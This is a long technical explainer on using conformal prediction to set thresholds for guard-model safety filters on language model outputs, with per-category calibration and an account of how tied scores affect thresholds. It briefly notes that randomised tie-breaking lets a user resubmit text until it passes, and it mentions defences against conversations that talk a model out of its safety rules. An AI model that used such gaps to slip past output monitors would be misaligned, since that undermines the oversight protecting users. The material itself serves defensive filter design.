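# Conformal guarantees for filtering and routing language model outputs by safety category

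## Safety filters, their errors and the guarantee sought

A safety filter is software that stands between a language model and its users and decides whether each piece of text goes through. It usually relies on a guard model, a classifier that scores a prompt or an output for harm. Someone has to choose a threshold for this score, which determines how much harmful text gets through and how much harmless text is blocked. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that Vladimir Vovk, Alex Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out in a 2005 book, can be used to choose the threshold from labelled examples so that one error rate, picked in advance, has a proven upper limit. The choice of error rate matters a great deal because several have similar names but can differ by a factor of a hundred.

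### From score to decision

A guard model is used only to judge whether a piece of content is safe and, if not, which policy it breaks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA. Some products screen only what users type, some only what the model writes, and some both. Screening the output matters because a harmless request can lead to a harmful answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns, several paragraphs in, into a synthesis route.

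*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) defines the guard as a function that takes a prompt and an output and returns a subset of a fixed list of safety categories, such as violence, sexual content, group hate and "safe". This list is the guard's taxonomy, and it varies considerably between guards. NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* labels text safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, lists which of 23 categories it violates, ranging from violence and malware to copyright and unauthorized advice. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) counts 14 categories for Meta's Llama Guard 4, 13 for WildGuard from the research institute Ai2, 10 for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and 4 for Google's ShieldGemma. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a small guard with no fixed list, which applies whatever policy the operator supplies at run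 time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works the same way. "Unsafe" therefore means different things for different guards. For example, reckless legal advice violates NVIDIA's policy but falls outside ShieldGemma's four categories.

The simplest filter releases outputs that score below a threshold and blocks the rest. A filter with two thresholds releases low-scoring outputs, blocks high-scoring ones and escalates those in between to a stronger model or a person. HaloGuard 2.0 scores a response token by token (a token is a word or part of one) and signals a stop when one token reaches 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70. The application using it then cuts the response off, replaces it with a safe one or sends it to review.

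Some guards output only a label, but choosing which labels count as unsafe works somewhat like setting a threshold. Qwen3Guard uses the labels safe, controversial and unsafe. When Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as safe, the guard caught 47% of the unsafe prompts in their test. Counting it as unsafe raised that to 84%, but precision, the share of flagged items that really are unsafe, fell from 89% to 69%.

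### How often current guards are wrong

Safety filters, or guards, make errors quite often. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards on 5,000 responses from four reasoning models, in English and Chinese. The best-balanced guard on these responses, Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard-8B, let through 10.6% of the unsafe ones and flagged 14.8% of the safe ones. Naming the right category is harder. Four of the guards could assign prompts to the benchmark's nine risk categories, and the best of them, gpt-oss-safeguard, reached an F1 score of 62% (F1 combines precision with recall, the share of the relevant items that the guard catches). PolyGuard-8B scored 17%, although it did very well at classifying prompts as safe or unsafe.

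These error rates vary between benchmarks because they depend on the traffic and who labelled it, as well as on the guard and its threshold. ShieldGemma flags far too much on TRACE, but its 2-billion-parameter version missed 54.5% of the unsafe prompts among the 79,331 that Harsh and colleagues assembled. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a test of medical questions, the same version blocked more than 98% of harmful queries and only 1.3% of benign ones. The set-ups differed, so this is not a controlled comparison. HaloGuard 2.0 allows a cleaner one, because its developers kept the model and the decision rule fixed across benchmarks. It missed 30.1% of unsafe responses and flagged 4.9% of safe ones on WildGuardTest, while on Aegis 2.0 it missed 7.9% and flagged 27.0%.

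Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. *ExpGuard* (2026) gives figures for an older guard, Aegis-Guard-D, on responses about finance, medicine and law. When the threshold is set so that the guard flags 1% of safe responses, it catches 34% of the harmful ones. When it is set to flag 5% of safe responses, the guard catches 69% of the harmful ones.

### Four rates that are easy to confuse

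Suppose a filter misses 5% of unsafe outputs and blocks 2% of safe ones. If 100 of 10,000 outputs (1%) are unsafe, the filter releases 5 of them and blocks 95. Of the 9,900 safe outputs, it blocks 198 and releases 9,702. The table gives the resulting rates, along with the rates if 20% of outputs are unsafe. The last row shows the share of blocked outputs that were safe, which is not one of the four rates but is the one operators notice most.

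| Rate | Counted out of | 1% unsafe | 20% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate: unsafe outputs that the filter releases | unsafe outputs | 5 / 100 = 5% | 100 / 2,000 = 5% |
| False alarm rate: safe outputs that the filter blocks or escalates | safe outputs | 198 / 9,900 = 2% | 160 / 8,000 = 2% |
| Share of all traffic that is both unsafe and released | all outputs | 5 / 10,000 = 0.05% | 100 / 10,000 = 1% |
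| Harm rate among released outputs | released outputs | 5 / 9,707 ≈ 0.05% | 100 / 7,940 ≈ 1.3% |
| Safe outputs among those blocked | blocked outputs | 198 / 293 ≈ 68% | 160 / 2,060 ≈ 8% |

Let π be the share of outputs that are unsafe, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate. The share of all outputs that are both unsafe and released is πm. The harm rate among released outputs is πm / (πm + (1 − π)(1 − f)).

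The miss rate and the false alarm rate do not change with π, provided the kinds of unsafe and safe outputs stay the same. The other rates depend on π. In the example, when the share of unsafe outputs rises from 1% to 20%, the harm rate among released outputs becomes about 24 times higher with the same guard and threshold.

When 1% of outputs are unsafe, the third and fourth rows are nearly equal because the filter releases nearly everything. They differ more when the filter blocks a lot. For example, a filter that ignores the text and blocks nine outputs in ten at random has a miss rate of 10%, about the same as the best-balanced guard on TRACE. Only 0.1% of all traffic is then both unsafe and released, but 1% of the outputs that users see are unsafe, the same share as with no filter.

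The effect of π is hard to see in benchmarks because they contain so much harmful text. In TRACE, 45% of the final responses are unsafe, and 83% of the responses that YuFeng-XGuard-8B flagged were unsafe. At the same miss and false alarm rates, if only 1% of outputs were unsafe, about 94% of what the guard blocks would be harmless. The best choice of model can also depend on π. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose language models as moderators. One of them, OLMo-2-7B, misses 54% of harmful items but seldom flags benign ones. With misses and false alarms weighted equally, it had the lowest expected loss of the models as long as harmful content made up no more than about 5% of traffic. It would be strange to prefer a safety filter that misses over half of harmful items, so this result mostly shows that the two errors should not be weighted equally.

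### Why a tuned threshold is not a bound

The usual way to set a threshold is to try several on a validation set, a batch of labelled examples held back from training, and keep one that gives the desired error rate. That rate is only an estimate of the filter's true error rate. If a filter misses 5 of 100 unsafe validation examples, its true miss rate could still be 8%, since a filter with that rate would miss 5 or fewer about 18% of the time. This calculation assumes the threshold was fixed beforehand. Picking the best-looking of many thresholds makes the observed miss rate more likely to understate the true one.

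Tuning a threshold and scoring it on the same data can overstate performance, by an amount that depends on the case. Lenin and colleagues found that tuning thresholds separately for each benchmark inflates the average F1 by about three points. When they chose a single rule on half of every benchmark and scored it on the other half, the average was 83.3, compared with 83.6 when they used the same data for both. The difference was therefore small with one rule and 12,347 responses. But tuning a threshold does not tell an operator how large the error could be. A finite-sample bound does, and it holds for the actual number of examples available, whereas many statistical results hold only as that number grows without limit.

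*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) shows that a threshold tuned on validation data can miss its target error rate on new data, though it tested phishing and spam email rather than model outputs. The target was a false alarm rate of 1%. With the language model Claude Sonnet 4 as the scorer, the tuned threshold gave a false alarm rate of 4.0% on the test emails. A conformal threshold gave 0.8%, but it lowered recall, the share of malicious emails caught, from 93.8% to 87.5%. With a fine-tuned BERT, a much smaller language model, the tuned threshold stayed within the target at 0.8%.

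The experiment is better evidence about the effect of coarse scores than about the effect of small samples. Sampling error can hardly explain the 4.0%, because the validation set held 1,705 legitimate emails, enough that chance would typically move a 1% rate by only about a quarter of a point. Bista and colleagues point instead to Claude's scores, which took only 11 distinct values. Any threshold therefore puts all emails with the same score on the same side, and the tuned threshold put a large block of legitimate emails on the wrong side.

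Calibrating the scores does not solve the problem either. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the items that receive 0.8 are unsafe. If 1% of outputs are unsafe, a guard that gives every output a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated but useless, because any threshold either releases everything or blocks everything. Real models show a milder form of this problem. Hu applied temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by one fitted number, and cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing a single decision, so both error rates stayed the same. Before temperature scaling, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error of the five models in the main ranking but also the highest miss rate.

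Exact calibration would determine one of the four rates, because the harm rate among released outputs would equal their average score. But people fit calibration on a finite sample, so it is never exact, and the fit comes without a margin of error for the rate that matters.

### The form of the promise

Conformal methods take the threshold from a calibration set: labelled examples that played no part in training the guard. The operator names a target level, written α, which is the error rate they are willing to accept. For the miss rate the promise then reads:

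> The probability that the filter releases a new unsafe output is at most α.

This holds for any fixed guard, however poor its scores, and for a calibration set of any size. It is also "distribution-free", meaning that it holds whatever the distribution of the texts and their scores. The method does require exchangeability, which means that the joint probability of the calibration examples and the new item does not depend on their order. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out that safety classifiers in use already depend on future inputs resembling the calibration data, and that when the inputs stop resembling it, no error signal appears until someone labels the new traffic.

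The calibration set determines which error rate is bounded. To bound the miss rate, the operator calibrates on unsafe outputs. Bista and colleagues calibrated only on legitimate emails, which bounds false alarms but not the share of phishing emails missed. *Conf-Guard* (2026), a method for stopping conversations in which a user tries to talk a model out of its safety rules, calibrates only on malicious conversations, so its bound applies to attacks. A bound over all conversations would be much weaker. If 1% of outputs are unsafe, a guarantee that at most 1% of all outputs are both unsafe and released holds even with the filter switched off.

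The guarantee averages over draws of the calibration set as well as over new outputs, so an unlucky draw can yield a threshold with an error rate above α. With 100 calibration emails, a target of 1% and BERT as the scorer, Bista and colleagues found false alarm rates that averaged 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, so the rate for an individual draw can exceed the target.

Operators who find that guarantee too loose can ask for a stronger one that adds a confidence level, 1 − δ. The filter's error rate is then at most α with at least that probability over the draw of the calibration set. Kang and colleagues use a high-probability bound of this kind, but they define risk as one minus the probability that the guard assigns to "safe". A guard that confidently classifies unsafe outputs as safe would therefore have a low certified risk.

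No version of the guarantee makes the guard better at telling safe outputs from unsafe ones. *Conf-Guard* acknowledges that halting every conversation before it starts would satisfy its guarantee, and a filter that blocks every output likewise has a miss rate of zero. Weak scores push a conformal threshold towards meeting its guarantee without being useful. In the email experiment, GPT-4o returned only ten distinct scores. The conformal threshold held its false alarm rate to 0.1%, well below the 1% target, but recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. Bista and colleagues write that they would reject that scorer for this task.

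## How conformal prediction sets a threshold

The proof behind a conformal threshold is mostly counting. An operator takes some outputs known to be unsafe and ranks them by the guard model's scores. If these outputs and the next unsafe output are exchangeable, the next one's score is equally likely to fall at any position in the ranking. The operator can therefore set the threshold so that only a small, known share of the positions lies on the side that the filter releases.

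### Origins

Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (1998), in *Learning by Transduction*, used an argument of this kind to work out how much confidence a single prediction deserves. Their classifier was a support-vector machine, whose boundary between two classes depends only on a few training examples, called support vectors. They gave the new example each possible label in turn and refitted the machine. Suppose the new example is a support vector when labelled "7", and only 5% of all the examples are support vectors. If "7" were right, the new example would have had only a 5% chance of being a support vector, which counts as evidence against "7". In a test on 100 handwritten digits, this method made five errors and the plain machine made one. Gammerman and colleagues therefore kept the plain machine's predictions and used their own method only to attach a confidence to them.

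Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer developed the general theory in their 2005 book. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), connects it to older statistical work on tolerance regions and rank tests, some of it from the 1940s. The full method refits the model for every candidate label of every new item, which is impractical with a language model. Most applications instead use split conformal prediction, which Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002. It trains the model once on one batch of data and sets the threshold on another. The calibration examples therefore cannot also be used to improve the model, but this matters little to an operator who downloads a guard that is already trained.

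### The rank argument

Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the guard's scores on n unsafe calibration outputs and Sₙ₊₁ its score on a new unsafe output. We assume for now that no two scores are equal, and rank all n + 1 from lowest to highest. Exactly one output holds each rank. Exchangeability means that swapping two outputs leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so each output has probability 1/(n + 1) of holding any given rank. The new output is therefore equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks.

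For example, with 199 unsafe calibration outputs and a target miss rate of 5%, the filter blocks every output that scores at or above the 10th smallest calibration score and releases the rest. It misses a new unsafe output only if that output's score is among the ten lowest of the 200 scores, which include its own. This happens with probability 10/200, or 5%.

In general, the operator computes k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down, and blocks everything at or above the k-th smallest calibration score. The probability of a miss is then k/(n + 1), which is at most α. Ties can only lower this probability, because the filter also blocks outputs that score exactly at the threshold. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, worked out the reverse rule for a spam filter, which is calibrated on legitimate emails and treats a message as spam if it scores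 above the k-th largest of their scores. This bounds the probability of treating a legitimate email as spam.

The "+ 1" is the only difference between the conformal rule and careful tuning on the same examples, and it matters when there are few examples. With 20 unsafe examples and a target of 5%, careful tuning allows one miss, so the threshold is the second-smallest score. The probability of missing the next unsafe output is then 2/21, or 9.5%, by the rank argument. The conformal rule allows no misses among the 20, which lowers the probability to 1/21, or 4.8%. With 2,000 examples, the two rules differ by at most one allowed miss.

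The rule also determines how many unsafe examples a target requires. If α(n + 1) is less than 1, then k is zero, no calibration score is low enough to serve as the threshold, and the filter has to block everything. To avoid this, the operator needs at least 1/α − 1 unsafe examples, which is 19 for a target of 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With only the minimum number, the lowest-scoring unsafe output alone sets the threshold, so one example with an unusually low score can make the filter block a large part of the safe traffic.

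The proof treats the new output exactly like the calibration outputs, so the guard must too. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that a model usually does better on its own training examples than on new ones. A guard trained on the calibration outputs would tend to score them higher than new unsafe outputs, which would make the threshold too high. A subtler version of this problem arises when an operator tries two guards on the calibration set and keeps the better-looking one, which also loses the guarantee. Bista and colleagues recommend training the scorer, choosing its settings on validation data, freezing it, and only then calibrating on separate examples. After any change to the model or its prompt, the operator has to calibrate again on fresh examples.

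### P-values and prediction sets

The same count gives each output a number of its own, the conformal p-value. For a new output with score s and a calibration set of unsafe outputs,

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or below s) / (n + 1).

A small p-value means that the output scores lower than nearly all the known unsafe ones. Releasing every output with p ≤ α gives the filter described above. For example, if 3 of the 199 calibration outputs score at or below the new output, its p-value is 4/200, or 2%, and a filter with a 5% target releases it. The 2% is not the probability that the output is unsafe, which also depends on how common unsafe outputs are and on how safe outputs score.

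P-values are useful when a system can take several actions. Bista and colleagues calibrate on legitimate emails, so a small p-value means that an email looks more suspicious than nearly all legitimate mail. Emails with p above 0.10 pass. Those between 0.01 and 0.10 go to an analyst, those between 0.005 and 0.01 go to a specialist, and the system blocks the rest. With one calibration set, they can guarantee that at most 10% of legitimate emails are reviewed or blocked, at most 1% reach a specialist or are blocked, and at most 0.5% are blocked.

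When there are several safety categories, conformal prediction returns a prediction set, the categories it cannot rule out. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) gives the standard recipe. The score of a calibration example is one minus the probability that the guard gives to the true category, so a high score here means a poor fit rather than harm. With 199 examples and a target error rate of 5%, the operator takes the 190th smallest score. If that score is 0.92, the prediction set for a new output contains every category to which the guard gives a probability of at least 0.08. For example, if the guard gives 0.55 to violence, 0.30 to "safe", 0.10 to privacy and 0.05 to sexual content, the set is violence, "safe" and privacy. By the rank argument, such sets contain the true category with probability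 at least 95%.

The guaranteed coverage rate is an average over safe and unsafe outputs. If only 1% of outputs are unsafe, a filter that releases an output only when its prediction set contains "safe" and nothing else could release every unsafe one and still meet a coverage guarantee of 99% or lower. Bounding the error rate within each category requires calibrating on examples from that category.

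### The average and the filter in use

The 5% miss rate in the worked example is an average over calibration sets, but the operator draws only one. The resulting filter's true miss rate is unlikely to be exactly 5%.

If the unsafe outputs are independent draws from one distribution, a somewhat stronger assumption than exchangeability, we can calculate how this rate varies. Let F(s) be the share of all unsafe outputs that score below s, and assume again that there are no ties. The filter's miss rate is the value of F at the threshold. Replacing each calibration score by its F value gives n independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1, and the miss rate is the k-th smallest of them. It therefore follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, regardless of the guard or the texts.

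In the example, the distribution is Beta(10, 190), which has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. The filter's true miss rate has a 46% chance of being above 5% and a 6% chance of being above 7.5%. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so 1,999 examples would reduce it to about half a percentage point.

Vovk's experiments with 4,601 spam and legitimate emails show this kind of spread. Vovk randomly split the emails eight times into a training set, 999 calibration messages and 1,000 test messages. With a target error rate of 5%, the observed rate ranged from 4.1% to 7.7% and averaged 5.75%. Part of this spread comes from the test sets, since 1,000 messages measure an error rate only roughly. By the formulas, the calibration draw and the test draw each contribute a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. *Conformal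 prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) estimates that about a million test examples are needed to make the test draw's contribution negligible. The average is still a little high, and Vovk notes that other random splits usually gave fewer errors.

In the email experiment with BERT, the standard deviation of the false alarm rate fell from 0.6 points with 100 calibration emails to 0.3 with 500 and 0.2 with 1,000, roughly in line with the square-root rule. Bista and colleagues recommend collecting at least 1,000 legitimate examples and having humans review everything until then.

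An operator can also ask for 95% confidence that the filter itself misses at most 5% of unsafe outputs. Vovk shows that the kth smallest score meets this kind of requirement if the probability of k − 1 or fewer successes in n independent trials, each with success probability α, is at most δ. With 199 examples and α and δ both set to 5%, the threshold moves from the 10th smallest score to the 5th smallest. The miss rate then averages 2.5%, and the chance that it exceeds 5% is just under 3%. The filter also blocks more safe outputs, and the minimum number of examples roughly triples.

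| Target miss rate | Fewest unsafe examples, guarantee on average | Fewest unsafe examples, 95% confidence in the filter itself |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

Vovk points out that this stronger guarantee is very similar to a much older one, in which a statistician fixes a classifier, counts its errors on held-out examples and computes an upper confidence limit on its error rate. Conformal prediction mostly adds convenience here, because operators can choose an error rate and get a threshold, instead of choosing a threshold and then finding out what error rate they can guarantee.

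### Valid with any score, useful only with a good one

If no scores tie, the filter in the example misses 5% of unsafe outputs on average, whether the guard is excellent or worthless. The guard's quality affects only how many safe outputs the filter blocks.

If the scores are random numbers unrelated to the text, safe and unsafe outputs score alike, so a filter that blocks 95% of the unsafe outputs also blocks 95% of the safe ones. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the equivalent for prediction sets, where random scores make each set a random selection of labels, just large enough to contain the right one at the guaranteed rate.

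At the other extreme, suppose the guard gives every unsafe output a higher score than any safe one. The filter blocks no safe outputs, but it still releases 5% of the unsafe ones because the rule uses the full error allowance, even though a slightly lower threshold would catch them all. An operator with a good guard should check the false alarm rate for several targets, on data kept apart from the calibration set, and pick a stricter target if it adds few false alarms. Vovk gives similar advice about not settling on a customary level such as 5%.

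### What coarse scores do

The full results of ConformalGuard, the October 2026 email study by Bista and colleagues, show that tied scores are the main practical problem for the theory. The researchers calibrated on 2,000 legitimate emails, again with a 1% target, and tested on 3,911 legitimate and 4,080 malicious ones. They trained BERT for the task, but only prompted Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for the probability that an email was phishing.

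| Scorer | Distinct scores | False alarm rate, tuned → conformal | Recall, tuned → conformal |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% → 0.6% | 99.6% → 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% → 0.8% | 93.8% → 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% → 0.1% | 88.7% → 56.4% |

GPT-4o gives the emails only ten distinct scores, so changing the threshold can produce only about ten different filters. One threshold gives a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and the next gives 1.5%. The emails that only the second threshold flags make up 1.4% of the legitimate test emails and 32% of the malicious ones. To keep the false alarm rate under 1%, the filter has to let all of them through.

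The same steps appear when the target changes. GPT-4o's filter made the same decisions at every target Bista and colleagues tried from 0.1% to 1%, and Claude's stayed the same when they raised the target from 1% to 5%. BERT's false alarm rate, by contrast, rose smoothly with the target. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) proves that a block of tied calibration examples can push the error rate below its usual value by at most the size of the block divided by n + 1. These blocks can be large when there are only ten possible scores.

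Rescaling the scores does not help. Bista and colleagues tried temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from scores to probabilities. For Claude and GPT-4o, both methods produced the same decisions as the plain tuned threshold, because emails that share a score before rescaling still share one afterwards.

Conformal prediction probably deserves less credit than the table suggests for lowering Claude's false alarms from 4.0% to 0.8%. With 2,000 calibration emails, the "+ 1" lowers the number of calibration emails that the filter may flag from 20 to 19, which cannot explain a fivefold difference. The treatment of ties is a better explanation. The conformal p-value counts every legitimate email tied with the new one against flagging it, so the filter flags a block of tied emails only if the whole block fits within the target. Tuning that counted ties the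 same way would probably have arrived at the same threshold. Bista and colleagues say that a raw threshold chosen with the test labels could reproduce the conformal decisions. The conformal rule offers a way to find that threshold before any test labels exist.

Adding some randomness to GPT-4o's answers made the scores finer, with 33 distinct values instead of 10, but recall under the conformal threshold dropped to 28.5%. Averaging three such runs produced 105 distinct scores and raised recall to 73.2%. The false alarm rate was about 0.5% in both cases. Finer scores evidently don't help if the extra detail is noise, and averaging removes some of that noise. However, averaging triples the cost of scoring, and the operator has to fix the averaging procedure before calibrating.

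The other remedy is to break ties at random. If G legitimate calibration emails score higher than the new email and E score the same, the system draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and sets p = (G + U(E + 1))/(n + 1). *Conformal prediction with local weights* (2023) traces this technique to the 2005 book and notes that, when the data are exchangeable, only rounding and ties can make the method stricter than its target. Random tie-breaking removes both effects, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the error probability is then exactly α. With GPT-4o, random tie-breaking raised recall to 80.0%. False alarms averaged 1.1%, slightly above the target because of chance in the test emails.

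The drawback is that the same email can get different decisions on different runs. For GPT-4o, 17.2% of the test decisions depended on the random number. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) argues that a patient would not want a diagnosis to change with a random seed. With a safety filter, a user could also resubmit the same text until a random draw lets it through. Bista and colleagues kept the deterministic rule for their system, and that seems right for a safety filter too, even if it lowers recall somewhat.

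The study used email screening only as a proxy for content filtering, and 71% of its malicious emails were ordinary spam. A simple classifier could identify an email's public source collection from its text with 97.7% accuracy. The scorers may have used such clues, so the recall figures could be too high. The calibration and test emails came from the same mix of collections, which is probably an easier test than real traffic.

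The effect of ties should carry over because it depends only on the order of the scores, but it works in the opposite direction in a filter calibrated on unsafe outputs. Suppose 5 of the 199 calibration outputs score below 0.2 and another 30 score exactly 0.2. The 10th smallest score is then 0.2, and the filter blocks everything from 0.2 upwards. It misses only about 2.5% of unsafe outputs, half of what the target allows, but it also blocks every safe output that scores 0.2. Raising the threshold just enough to let those through would increase the miss rate to nearly 18%. An operator can check for large groups of tied scores before collecting any calibration labels by counting the distinct scores the guard gives to a sample of ordinary traffic.

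## Guarantees for each safety category, topic or prompt

A threshold calibrated on all unsafe outputs together bounds only the average miss rate, so a filter can meet the bound while missing a large share of one category. Suppose privacy violations make up 10% of unsafe outputs. A filter that releases half of them and catches all other unsafe outputs has an overall miss rate of 5%. A marginal guarantee at level α allows a miss rate of up to α/w in a category that makes up a share w of unsafe outputs. If w is below α, the filter can release every output in the category and still meet the guarantee.

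Error rates can differ widely between categories even when the overall rate is close to its target. In Vovk's spam experiment, the overall error rate averaged 5.75% against a target of 5%, but it was 9.06% for spam and 3.64% for legitimate email. It was 6.70% for messages with few dollar signs and 2.86% for messages with many. Tiffany Ding and colleagues, in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, report a wider gap on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their prediction sets contained the right class 89.8% of the time overall, against a target of 90%, but 99.2% of the time for flamingos and only 50.8% for water jugs.

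### One threshold for each category

The obvious remedy is to calibrate each category on its own examples, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. For each category c, the operator applies the usual conformal rule to the guard's scores for c on the calibration outputs in that category, which gives a threshold t_c.

Nobody knows in advance which category a new output belongs to, so the filter checks them all and blocks the output if any category's score reaches its threshold. An output that really belongs to c can get through only if its score for c is below t_c. The rank argument, applied within c, then gives a category-conditional guarantee:

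> The probability that the filter releases a new output that belongs to c is at most α, for every category c.

Vovk proves this assuming only exchangeability. In the spam experiment, separate calibration brought the average error rates to 5.10% for legitimate email and 5.15% for spam. The target can also differ between categories, so an operator could accept a miss rate of 5% for defamation but only 0.5% for the sexual exploitation of children.

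Setting a threshold for each category causes more false alarms, because a safe output then has to pass every threshold. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), a study of attacks that make guards flag harmless inputs, lists 13 hazard categories for Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision. If each of 13 thresholds blocks 1% of safe outputs, the filter blocks between 1% and 13% of them, depending on how much the false alarms overlap. If a guard gives only one overall harm score, the lowest of the 13 thresholds applies to every output, so the category that the guard recognises worst determines how much safe text the filter blocks.

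### Finding enough examples of rare harms

With a target of 1%, each category needs at least 99 examples, or 1,287 for all 13. For 95% confidence in each threshold, each category needs 299. If the categories have independent calibration sets, there is still nearly an even chance that at least one of the 13 thresholds is too loose. To be 95% confident in all of them at once, the operator can divide the 5% risk of failure equally among them, which requires 554 examples per category, or 7,202 in total.

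Those totals are manageable, but the examples may be too hard to find. If 1% of outputs are unsafe and 1% of the unsafe ones fall in a given category, operators have to label about a million randomly chosen outputs to find 99 examples. They can search for examples or write their own instead, but these may not be exchangeable with real traffic.

If one category has fewer than the minimum number of examples, the filter has to block everything. To avoid this, the operator must loosen that category's target, pool the category with others or give up its guarantee.

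When a category has barely more than the minimum number of examples, its threshold can vary widely between calibration sets. Ding and colleagues calculate that a class with ten examples and a 90% target has about an 11% chance of coverage below 80%. Among 100 such classes, about 11 would typically have coverage that low, even though the guarantee holds for each class on average over calibration sets. Vovk suggests having at least about 100 examples in the typical category.

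### Pooling similar categories

Ding and colleagues pool calibration examples across classes with similar score distributions. They split the calibration set in two. They use the first part to summarise each class by a few quantiles of its scores and group classes with similar quantiles using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. They use the second part to compute one threshold per cluster from the examples of all its classes.

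The table gives their results on ImageNet with a 90% target. The gap is the average distance, in percentage points, between a class's coverage and the target. The size is the average number of classes in a prediction set.

| Average examples per class | One threshold for all classes | One threshold per class | One threshold per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | gap 5.2, size 1.9 | gap 7.7, size 354.4 | gap 4.9, size 2.5 |
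| 20 | gap 5.2, size 1.9 | gap 5.4, size 23.0 | gap 3.9, size 2.7 |
| 50 | gap 5.3, size 1.9 | gap 3.4, size 5.1 | gap 3.1, size 2.6 |
| 75 | gap 5.2, size 1.9 | gap 2.8, size 4.2 | gap 2.8, size 2.7 |

With ten examples per class, separate thresholds even out coverage less well than a single threshold, although that is their purpose. At about 75 examples per class, they even it out as well as clustering does, but their sets are still larger, which in a safety filter would mean more blocked safe outputs. The difference in set size is greater when class sizes are uneven. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs with 663 classes of very different sizes, separate thresholds gave sets of 55 classes on average at 75 examples per class, compared with fewer than four with clustering. Ding and colleagues recommend separate thresholds once the rarest class has at least about 100 examples,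 though they warn that the boundary depends on the data.

Pooling gives up the guarantee for each individual class, which *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) describes as sacrificing strict conditional validity. The remaining guarantee applies to each cluster and bounds an average over its classes. Ding and colleagues also prove a weaker bound for each class. If the cumulative score distributions of any two classes in a cluster differ by at most ε at every point, the error rate in each class is at most α + ε. With a 5% target and an ε of ten percentage points, a filter could therefore miss 15% of a category.

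For a rare harm, this bound is hard to use because ε is unknown. With 20 examples of a category, we can estimate its score distribution only to within about 30 percentage points, using the standard 95% confidence band. Classes with too few examples to cluster go into a separate group that uses the threshold for the whole calibration set, and the guarantee for clusters does not apply to them. Some of the most serious harms in a safety taxonomy could fall into this group.

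The method also works better with hundreds of classes than with a dozen. For 13 categories with 20 examples each and a 5% target, Ding and colleagues' rule of thumb gives a single cluster, so every category gets the same threshold. An operator in that position would probably do better to have a person review anything to which the guard gives even a slightly raised score for the rare category.

### Outputs that belong to several categories

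A reply that threatens someone and gives their home address is both violent and a breach of privacy. Guards such as the one Kang and colleagues define can return both labels, but the standard method for building prediction sets assumes that each example has exactly one label.

The filter with a threshold for each category needs no change to handle a reply labelled as both violence and privacy. The operator uses the reply to calibrate both thresholds, and each category's guarantee then covers all outputs with that label, whatever other labels they have. The reply gets through only if it scores below both thresholds, so a second label can only make a miss less likely.

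Naming every label correctly is harder when a reply has more than one. If a reply has two labels and the method wrongly rules out each with a probability of 5%, the chance that it loses at least one can be as high as 10%. Losing one label doesn't affect whether the filter blocks the reply, but it matters if the labels determine which specialist sees it. Treating each combination of labels as its own category would bring the chance of error back to 5%, but 13 categories have 8,191 possible combinations, and most would have no examples.

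Kang and colleagues' certificate bounds only the overall risk, so the bound can be low even when performance on a single rare category is very poor.

### Why a guarantee for every prompt is impossible

A guarantee for a category still averages over very different texts. One item in Hu's benchmark is a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. It contains no slur, and OLMo-2-7B let it through. A filter could meet its target for hate speech as a whole by catching nearly all the slurs, even while missing many statements like this one.

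The strongest guarantee would hold for each prompt separately. A language model can answer the same prompt in many ways, and at most 5%, say, of the unsafe answers to any given prompt would get through. Vovk and Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved that no useful method can offer this. Their argument, applied to a filter, has three premises:

- The guarantee holds whatever the distribution of prompts, outputs and labels.
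- It holds for practically every prompt, not just on average.
- Each individual prompt is so rare that the calibration set almost certainly contains no copy of it.

Suppose the filter is useful, so it releases well over 5% of the outputs in some region of harmless prompts. We can choose a part of this region so small that the calibration set probably contains nothing from it. If that part receives one prompt in a million, a set of 2,000 calibration examples has a 0.2% chance of containing any from it.

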